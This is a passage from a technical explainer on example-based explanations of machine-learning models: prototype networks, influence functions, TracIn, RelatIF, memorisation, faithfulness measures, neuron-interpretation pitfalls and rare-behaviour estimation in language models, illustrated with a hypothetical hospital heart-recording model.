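An unfamiliar input causes a different problem, because softmax always divides the full probability among the known classes. Suppose each class has ten prototypes, all with a weight of 1, and an unfamiliar recording has a squared distance of 1.5 from every disorder prototype and 4.5 from every normal one. The similarities are 0.51 and 0.20, so the totals are 5.1 and 2.0, and the network reports a 96 percent probability of the disorder. Ten poor matches can therefore produce a more confident prediction than one good match, such as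 the one that scored 3.93 in the earlier example.

### Abstaining and correcting prototypes

The network could abstain when its highest similarity to any prototype is low. A threshold of 1 on that similarity would send the strange recording to a cardiologist, whereas a threshold on the probability would not. As with credibility from neighbours, the hospital would have to set the threshold using ordinary recordings kept out of training.

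The rule has a weakness. Each similarity comes from the best-matching segment, so a recording of an unfamiliar disorder would pass if it contained one ordinary beat, as most recordings probably do. The patient with the notch would pass for the same reason. The effect of such a rule on prototype networks is also uncertain. None of the 22 measures that Schlinge and colleagues applied tests whether a network can detect when an input resembles none of its prototypes.

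Another remedy is to remove bad prototypes. Chen and colleagues propose an automatic rule that deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because such prototypes usually show background. Schlinge and colleagues found that the rule deleted about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 69.1 percent, but many background prototypes remained.

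Michalski and colleagues let users split a prototype instead. Their method, YoursProtoP, builds on PIP-Net and looks for prototypes whose strongest patches form two distinct groups. A user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. The program then duplicates the prototype and trains one copy on each concept while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it retrains the class weights of the two copies.

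In a study with 54 people, each participant reviewed the ten most suspicious prototypes from one of three datasets, which took six to ten minutes on average.

| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between users' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

When the program chose the two concepts itself, the purity of the bird prototypes it split rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. But on a set of artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Participants rated splits made from labels they had just supplied, which may have made their ratings more favourable. The study shows that users can tidy up an explanation in a few minutes, but it did not test whether doing so helps them notice a wrong prediction.

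Splitting could help with the notch only if some prototype already responds to it. The method needs at least two patches of each concept among a prototype's strongest matches, and patches from ten rare recordings would seldom rank that high against patches from 990 common ones. If the hospital already knows which ten recordings show the rare form, it would do better to give that form its own label and retrain the network. The new class would get ten prototypes, and the projection stage would place each on a segment from one of those recordings. The hospital would still have to test the network on new recordings of that form.

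## Finding the training examples that shaped a prediction

The training examples with the most influence on a prediction are those whose removal or extra weight would change it most. They do not always resemble the query.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two classifiers trained to distinguish dogs from fish, on a photograph of a fish that both labeled correctly. One classifier used distances between raw pixels, and training images far from the photograph in pixel distance had almost no influence on its prediction. The other used a neural network's features, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs whose features were very different from the fish's. A dog image can help because a classifier that learns to score its features as "not fish" also gives a higher fish score to images with the opposite features.

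In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) compared the effects of removing training examples with high estimated influence and removing nearest neighbours. For each of 100 images of handwritten digits, they retrained a classifier without one training example. The loss on the image rose by an average of 0.0106 when they left out the example with the highest estimated influence, and by 0.0048 when they left out the nearest neighbour. Both figures have standard errors of about 0.0024, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

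### Reweighting one training example

Measuring the influence of every heart recording by removing it and retraining would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. If training example $z_j$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

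$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,l(z_j,\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla l(z_j,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the parameters shift by a small amount $\Delta$. The shift changes the gradient of the average loss by about $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Before the shift that gradient was zero, so $H\Delta+\epsilon g_j\approx 0$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_j$. Solving for the shift gives

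$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}g_j$$

This shift changes the loss on the query by about $g_q^\top\Delta$, where $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, usually with the predicted class as its label. Removing $z_j$ from a training set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Removal therefore raises the query's loss by about $1/n$ times

$$I(z_j,z_q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_j$$

This is the influence of $z_j$ on the query. A positive value means the example supported the prediction, and a negative value means it worked against it. Some papers, including Koh and Liang's, use the opposite sign.

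The query's gradient $g_q$ shows which parameter changes affect this prediction. The training example's gradient $g_j$ is long if the model fits that example badly. In two-class logistic regression, its length is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the example's label. If the feature vectors are the same length, an example with $p = 0.1$ has a gradient 90 times as long as one with $p = 0.99$.

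The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as resistance from the other training examples. If many examples depend on a parameter, the average loss curves sharply along that parameter, so a single example can barely change its value. A single example can change the value much more easily if the parameter matters for only a handful of patients.

Koh and Liang used influence to trace a model's errors on a rare group to its training data. Their logistic regression model predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, because 14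 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A set of prototypes would almost certainly have left out all four children.

The researchers had planted this fault, and logistic regression suits the formula well. A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product $H^{-1}g_q$ without building the full matrix, then reuse the result for every training example.

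### Tracing the training run or repeating it

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Each time the training program uses an example, it moves the parameters a small step against that example's gradient. If the query's gradient points in a similar direction, the step also lowers the query's loss. Their method, TracIn, adds up these effects over $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters that the developer saved during training:

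$$\text{TracIn}(z_j,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla l(z_j,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla l(z_q,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ for the step size. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In a search for mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint found more deer and frogs, and a later one found more trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

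Gradient tracing and removal can give different results for near copies. Suppose the ten recordings of the rare heart disorder are almost identical and the model has learned to recognise them. Removing any one leaves nine, so each may have almost no influence when measured by removal, even though the model learned the disorder from the ten together. TracIn, which traces gradients, credits each recording for the training steps that used it.

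Datamodels rely on repeated training instead of gradients. A developer trains many models on random subsets of the training data and records how each performs on the query (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024, *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*). A linear model then predicts that performance as $b+\sum_j w_j s_j$, where $s_j$ is 1 if the subset contained example $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_j$ is the example's importance. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss, but it takes a great deal of computing.

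### Why outliers dominate the lists

Influence methods tend to show too many unusual cases, which prototype methods tend to leave out. The main reason is that class outliers have long gradients, which give them a large influence on many predictions at once. A class outlier is a training example on which the model has high loss because the example is ambiguous, mislabelled or unlike its class.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and its Hessian is the identity matrix, so that influence is the dot product of two gradients. Cases A and B are ordinary, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an outlier has gradient (6, 8) and length 10. The two queries have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

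| Training example | Influence on query 1 | Influence on query 2 | Query 1, divided by length | Query 2, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier | 6 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Plain influence scores rank the outlier as the top explanation for both queries, even though training example A perfectly matches query 1 and B perfectly matches query 2. Dividing each score by the length of the training example's gradient puts the matching example first for each query.

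Barshan and colleagues' method, RelatIF, makes this correction for any Hessian. It looks for the example that would change the query's loss most for a fixed, small change in the model. One version fixes the size of the change in the parameters and ranks examples by

$$\frac{\lvert I(z_j,z_q)\rvert}{\lVert H^{-1}g_j\rVert}$$

The other version holds the expected change in the model's losses fixed and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, $\sqrt{I(z_j,z_j)}$. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, both versions divide by the length of the gradient.

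The correction makes a large difference. Barshan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence selected only 4,869 different images out of a possible 50,000, and the network gave the correct class of these images an average probability of 0.51. RelatIF selected about 26,430, with an average probability of about 0.93.

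The RelatIF examples are also easier to understand. When a network correctly classified the surname "Vasyukov" as Russian, the top examples by plain influence were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Jugai" and "Tokovoi". RelatIF returned names like "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov". In the retraining test on handwritten digits, removing RelatIF's examples still raised the query's loss by about 0.0085, compared with 0.0106 for plain influence, but changed the parameters only about a tenth as much.

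A developer who wants to clean a dataset may prefer the uncorrected lists. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on itself. The first 20 percent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels. To explain individual predictions, however, they removed misclassified training examples from the lists because the same ones kept appearing for different queries. As in retrieval, such a filter can remove every example of a rare form.

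### The cost of suppressing outliers

Nematov and colleagues object that RelatIF removes examples readers need. They evaluated explanations on three measures. Relevance is the average similarity between a query and the examples in its explanation. Distinguishability is how much explanations differ between queries, which they measured partly by the overlap between two random explanations. Correctness is how often an explanation reveals a rule the model has learned.

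To measure correctness, they planted rules in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. One rule made every French message spam, and another did the same for short messages with a question mark. They checked that the model had learned each rule, then explained its predictions for messages that met the rule's condition. Correctness is the share of examples shown that also met the condition, whether they followed the rule or broke it. The table gives the results for explanations with five examples.

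| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

RelatIF did best on relevance and overlap in a separate test on photographs of dogs and fish. However, it usually failed to reveal the rule. Nematov and colleagues attribute this failure to the high loss of the messages the rule covered, especially the few that broke it. RelatIF treated these messages as outliers and ranked them low.

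This is a serious objection, because the messages that broke the rule were both rare and informative. But the correctness score covers only queries that meet the rule's condition, so a method that showed the same five French messages for every query would get a perfect score on the French rule. A stricter test would also check that French messages don't appear in the explanations for other messages.

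The heart model that misclassifies the rare form as normal shows why it helps to list opponents as well as proponents. Suppose the model gives each of the ten rare recordings a probability of 0.02 for its label, "disorder", and gives a typical normal recording 0.98 for "normal". If influence is computed from the last layer only, with an identity Hessian and embeddings of similar size, each rare recording's gradient is about 49 times as long as the normal recording's. For a new patient with the rare form, nearest-neighbour retrieval would probably show three normal traces, while a list of opponents to the prediction "normal" would probably start with the ten rare recordings.

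RelatIF would cancel the factor of 49, but the ten recordings could still rank high because few others labelled "disorder" have embeddings so close to the query. As with a search by label, a healthy patient with a similar embedding would get much the same list, so the list is evidence about the model rather than about whether the patient has a disorder.

### Predictions that depend on one training example

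The best evidence for showing single unusual examples comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measured influence by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data. The influence of an example is the difference in how often two groups of networks get the query right:

$$\Pr[\text{query correct}\mid z_j\in S]-\Pr[\text{query correct}\mid z_j\notin S]$$

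where $S$ is the subset that a network trained on. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 would have seen a given example and 1,200 would not. If 80 percent of the networks that saw it classified the query correctly, and 50 percent of the others did, the influence would be 0.3. An example's influence on itself measures memorisation, meaning how much the network needs to see the example in order to get its label right.

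Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images with an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found 1,462 test images with at least one such training image, about 3 percent of the test set. Of these, 1,298 had only one. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they found 888 such test images, about 9 percent of the test set, and 774 of these had only one such training image.

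They then retrained the CIFAR-100 network without the influential training images (at most 1,015 of 50,000). Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 percentage points. So for many of those 888 images, a page of typical cases would leave out the training image that most affected the prediction.

In pairs with an influence above 0.4, the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 percent of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs. An image with a single partner may also depend on other training images whose influence fell just short of the threshold for counting as a pair.

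The experiment supports Feldman's earlier theory. If a dataset contains many rare kinds of case, a network has to memorise single examples to do well on them, and it cannot distinguish in advance between useful unusual examples and mislabelled ones. Any method that suppresses examples because of their high loss may therefore remove the only past case that resembles a patient's, along with the labelling errors. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory and suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

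Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method that kept one trained network's embeddings and retrained only the last layer on each subset. It found 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 when they trained the full network, and most of its high-influence pairs had no visible similarity. Memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers. Developers often compute influence from the last layer alone to save time, so they may miss the rare examples that matter most. The choice of layer also matters in language models, where *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that middle attention layers often give more reliable estimates of influence than the embedding layer at the start.

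### How accurate the estimates are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks break this assumption, because their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching one. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes, but their network had only about 2,600 parameters.

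Influence estimates were much less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining for the handwritten digit that each network got most badly wrong. The correlation was 0.95 for a network of about 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. For two ImageNet photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.51 without it.

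On ImageNet, the retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the full model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the two photographs changed by 0.68. That change could easily hide the effect of removing one image from more than a million. They suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of examples instead.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. Retraining starts again from random parameters and may settle at a different low point. An influence estimate describes a small adjustment to the model that already exists. If $\theta^s$ stands for that model's parameters, the adjusted parameters minimise

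$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,l(z_j,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ penalises changes in the prediction for training example $i$, the middle term reduces the weight of $z_j$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For networks trained on handwritten digits, they removed randomly chosen training examples and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives.

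| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the same model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so the correlations in the first two columns are rough. But the difference between them and the last column is far too consistent to be due to chance.

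Bae and colleagues' argument means the method is still useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it limits what an explanation can claim. A developer can tell a cardiologist that the model's prediction is sensitive to a certain training recording. The estimate does not support the more natural claim that the model would have predicted something else if it had been trained without that recording.

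Recent work on language models has largely accepted this reading. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets its scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining. Other papers now test estimates on groups of training examples, as Basu and colleagues suggested. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) trains 100 versions of the language model GPT-2, each on half of the training data, and checks whether summed influence scores correctly rank their losses.

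In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) asked whether influential training sentences contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and second versions without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test sentences that only the full model got right, then looked at the ten training sentences that most strongly favoured the correct version over a wrong one.

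For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten training examples contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30 percent, whereas a simple keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the best result was 35 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

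The estimates could still be right despite these low scores. Many of the other sentences were partly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, for example Paris but not France. A model may learn facts partly from such sentences. Removing the sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only three to four percentage points.

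Correcting for gradient length also introduced a bias toward very short texts. About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the correction increases the weight of a single mention in a very short text. The same kind of correction removed irrelevant outliers in Barshan and colleagues' experiments, but here it promoted text that would explain little to a reader.

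With only 10,000 recordings, the hospital may be able to measure the influence of the cases it cares about most, rather than estimate it. It could train 20 models on all the recordings and 20 without the ten rare ones, then compare how often each group recognises the rare form in new patients. If both groups recognise it equally often, the models have not learned the rare form from those ten recordings, even if the ten rank high on a list of influential examples.

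## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour the examples cover

An example helps someone predict a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way on other inputs. A cardiologist who sees a recording that the heart model classifies as normal will expect the same prediction for similar recordings. The hospital can test that expectation on recordings that were not used to choose the examples. The coverage of a set of examples is the share of inputs for which they correctly indicate the model's prediction.

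### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that apply to many kinds of explanation. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$, and let $e(x)$ be its explanation, in this case the nearest example in a fixed set. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction:

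$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is a random input from the population on which the hospital uses the model. Suppose 100 recordings have the same nearest example, and the model predicts "normal" for 90 of them and "disorder" for 10. Consistency is 0.9 for each of the 90 and 0.1 for each of the 10, so the average is 0.82.

This definition compares the model's predictions for the inputs with one another, but not with its prediction for the example. If the model predicted "disorder" for all 100 recordings and "normal" for the example, consistency would be perfect even though the example was misleading. A practical test should therefore also compare the prediction for each recording with the prediction for the example.

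Sufficiency covers every input to which the explanation applies, even if that input would receive a different explanation:

$$m^s(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr]$$

Measuring sufficiency requires a rule for when an example applies to an input. One rule is that an example applies to the inputs that are closer to it than to any other example in the set, which makes sufficiency equal to consistency. Another is that it applies to every input within a stated distance $\tau$.

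Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a person cannot easily check the nearest-example rule. Suppose the set contains 50 recordings and the cardiologist sees one of them. To find out whether it applies to a new patient, the cardiologist would have to compare the patient's recording with the other 49 as well, and adding a 51st could change the answer. With a stated distance, the cardiologist needs only the example, the new recording and the distance between them, although a program would have to compute that distance if it depends on embeddings. A stated distance also leaves some recordings without an example, whereas the nearest-example rule gives every recording one.

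Consistency is harder to estimate when there are many possible explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator groups held-out inputs by explanation and finds how many others in each input's group have the same prediction. An input that is alone in its group counts as zero. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 held-out recordings. If it uses 50 examples about equally often, almost every recording will have company. If any of the 10,000 training recordings can be the nearest example, and all are equally likely, the chance that a held-out recording is alone is

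$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}999}\approx 0.82$$

A perfectly consistent system would then get an estimate of about 0.18. Dasgupta and colleagues saw the same effect when they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both the model and its explanation. The true consistency was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records.

In the extreme case, no amount of data is enough to tell a consistent system from an inconsistent one. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a system that gives every input its own explanation, which has a true consistency of 1, and another that gives each pair of inputs with opposite predictions a shared explanation, which has a true consistency of 0.5. A finite sample from an infinite population will contain no complete pair, so both systems look the same.

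Both measures also depend on the population. An explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. A rule-based method was the most consistent in one population, and a feature-importance method was the most consistent in the other.

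### What a random sample can rule out

If a form makes up a share $s$ of the inputs, the chance that none of $m$ randomly chosen examples contains it is $(1-s)^m$. The rare form of the heart disorder makes up 1 percent of the recordings labelled "disorder" and 0.1 percent of all recordings.

| Share of inputs | Chance that 100 random examples miss the form | Examples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
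|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 2,995 |

This arithmetic applies only to random selection. Prototypes are selected by a different rule, and the rare form could have no chance of appearing in a set of 50 chosen by MMD-critic.

A similar calculation shows how little a clean test record proves. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

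$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 trials without a failure, that rate is about 0.3 percent. If the heart model misses every patient with the rare form and makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is 0.1 percent, and 1,000 random recordings would have a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. Ten recordings from each of 100 patients would be weaker evidence than 1,000 recordings from different patients, because recordings from the same patient are not independent.

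A finite set of examples also cannot determine what a model does on other inputs. A copy of the heart model could have one extra rule that reverses the prediction for any recording with the notch. If none of the examples has the notch, the two models agree on all of them but disagree on every patient with the rare form. Someone who knows only the examples cannot tell which model the hospital is using.

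To generalise from the examples to other inputs, the reader must assume, for instance, that predictions rarely change within a certain distance of an example or that future patients will resemble past ones. The hospital can test the first assumption on held-out recordings, but the second can fail without warning when the hospital buys a new machine.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Researchers also use examples to explain parts of a model. For each input, a neuron produces one number, called its activation. To find out what the neuron represents, researchers commonly sort a dataset by activation and look for a pattern in the inputs with the highest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the pattern can depend on the dataset.

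"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines a language model from Google that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Neuron 221 produces one of those numbers, and the sentences that activated it most strongly differed between datasets. In a collection of online questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear pattern but missed the others.

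Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the embedding, or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
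| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons, looked just as meaningful as those for individual neurons. Coherent top examples are therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents one concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences that are close together in the embedding tend to be alike, so a cluster at the edge will show a pattern. People are also good at finding patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 30 in 52.

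Some directions in the embedding did have a stable meaning. For 1.9 percent of the pairs of neurons and common words that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more often than chance would produce. In any single dataset, the figure was between 23 and 30 percent, so most of the relationships visible in one dataset did not hold in all four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For the hospital, that means checking examples from its own archive against recordings from other clinics and machines.

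### Testing descriptions based on top examples

A description of a neuron can wrongly include inputs that do not activate it or leave out inputs that do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for both errors in 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The 300 came from the small fraction of descriptions with the highest scores. On average, 64 percent of the test phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the description fitted only 50 percent of the phrases that activated it. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

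The original scores had missed these errors because each relied on only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that reads "2000 and 2001". If 0.1 percent of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages exposes the mistake is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.5\%$$

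They avoided this problem by writing test sentences for each description instead of waiting for the relevant words to turn up.

More recent work often studies features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that divides an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated each feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that looked easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. In a blinded check, people rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that activated it.

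Most of the interpretable features passed this test, but it excluded rare ones. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating examples from two million tokens of text, and this filter and another left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features. Rare features are difficult for other methods too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analysed 100 failed descriptions and attributed 18 percent of the failures to features that were active too rarely to provide enough examples for a description.

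A feature's behaviour is easier to predict from examples that include inputs that barely activate it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave a language model examples for a feature of an image network and asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 62.8 percent with a written description based on the images that activated the feature most, 66.3 percent with those images, and 73.0 percent when images that barely activated the feature were added. Adding the low-activation images improved accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and network, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

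Examples from the middle of the activation range also matter. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that for harder-to-interpret features, accuracy drops sharply between the most and least strongly activating examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that takes up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, then tests the resulting descriptions on separate articles. Some test passages are deliberately difficult because they activate a similar feature but not the one being described.

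Neurons may still have a clear meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that many seemed confusing only because researchers had described them badly. One well-known image neuron responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

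The examples that don't activate the neuron are important to this argument, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' result. But an explanation can get a neuron's main meaning right and still leave out rare behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers will be able to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

### Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs

Random sampling becomes expensive when a behaviour is very rare, while a deliberate search for failures finds examples without showing how common they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine a search with an estimate of probability. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its responses. They used it to study responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost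 endlessly, both of which waste computing resources. It works as follows:

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the embedding of a second language model, the surrogate, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt.
2. Send 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and score the responses, for example by length.
3. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold for the next round.
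4. Make small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are 1,000 samples again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the samples reach the target.

Each threshold keeps a tenth of the probability. If the last of $m$ rounds contains $n_F$ samples that reach the target, the estimate is

$$\hat p=0.1^{\,m-1}\times\frac{n_F}{1{,}000}$$

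For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the 100 longest responses in the first round had at least 3,706 tokens. In the second round, 131 of the 1,000 samples reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated share of responses that long is 0.1 × 0.131, or 1.3 percent. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.034 percent after four rounds and 3,700 responses. At that rate, 3,700 random prompts would produce only one or two such responses on average.

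The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate, because it determines which prompts are likely. The table shows the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens for five of the ten open-weight models in the study.

| Model under test | Model as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
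| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron Nano, the choice of surrogate changed the estimate by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates for ordinary use. A formula picks the token strings used as prompts, and few users would type them. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of them.

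Eshra and colleagues checked the method against direct sampling in four settings, and the average of five runs fell within the 95 percent confidence interval in each. They did not validate the method for much smaller probabilities, and tied scores can bias the estimates. Still, the method provides examples at each level of severity and estimates how common that level is, which a list of failures does not.

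RareTrap needs a score, such as response length, that rises gradually as an input gets closer to the failure. There is no such score for the heart model's mistake on the rare form. The model predicts "normal", and the error can be detected only with a correct label, so the hospital needs labelled recordings instead.

### An audit of the heart model

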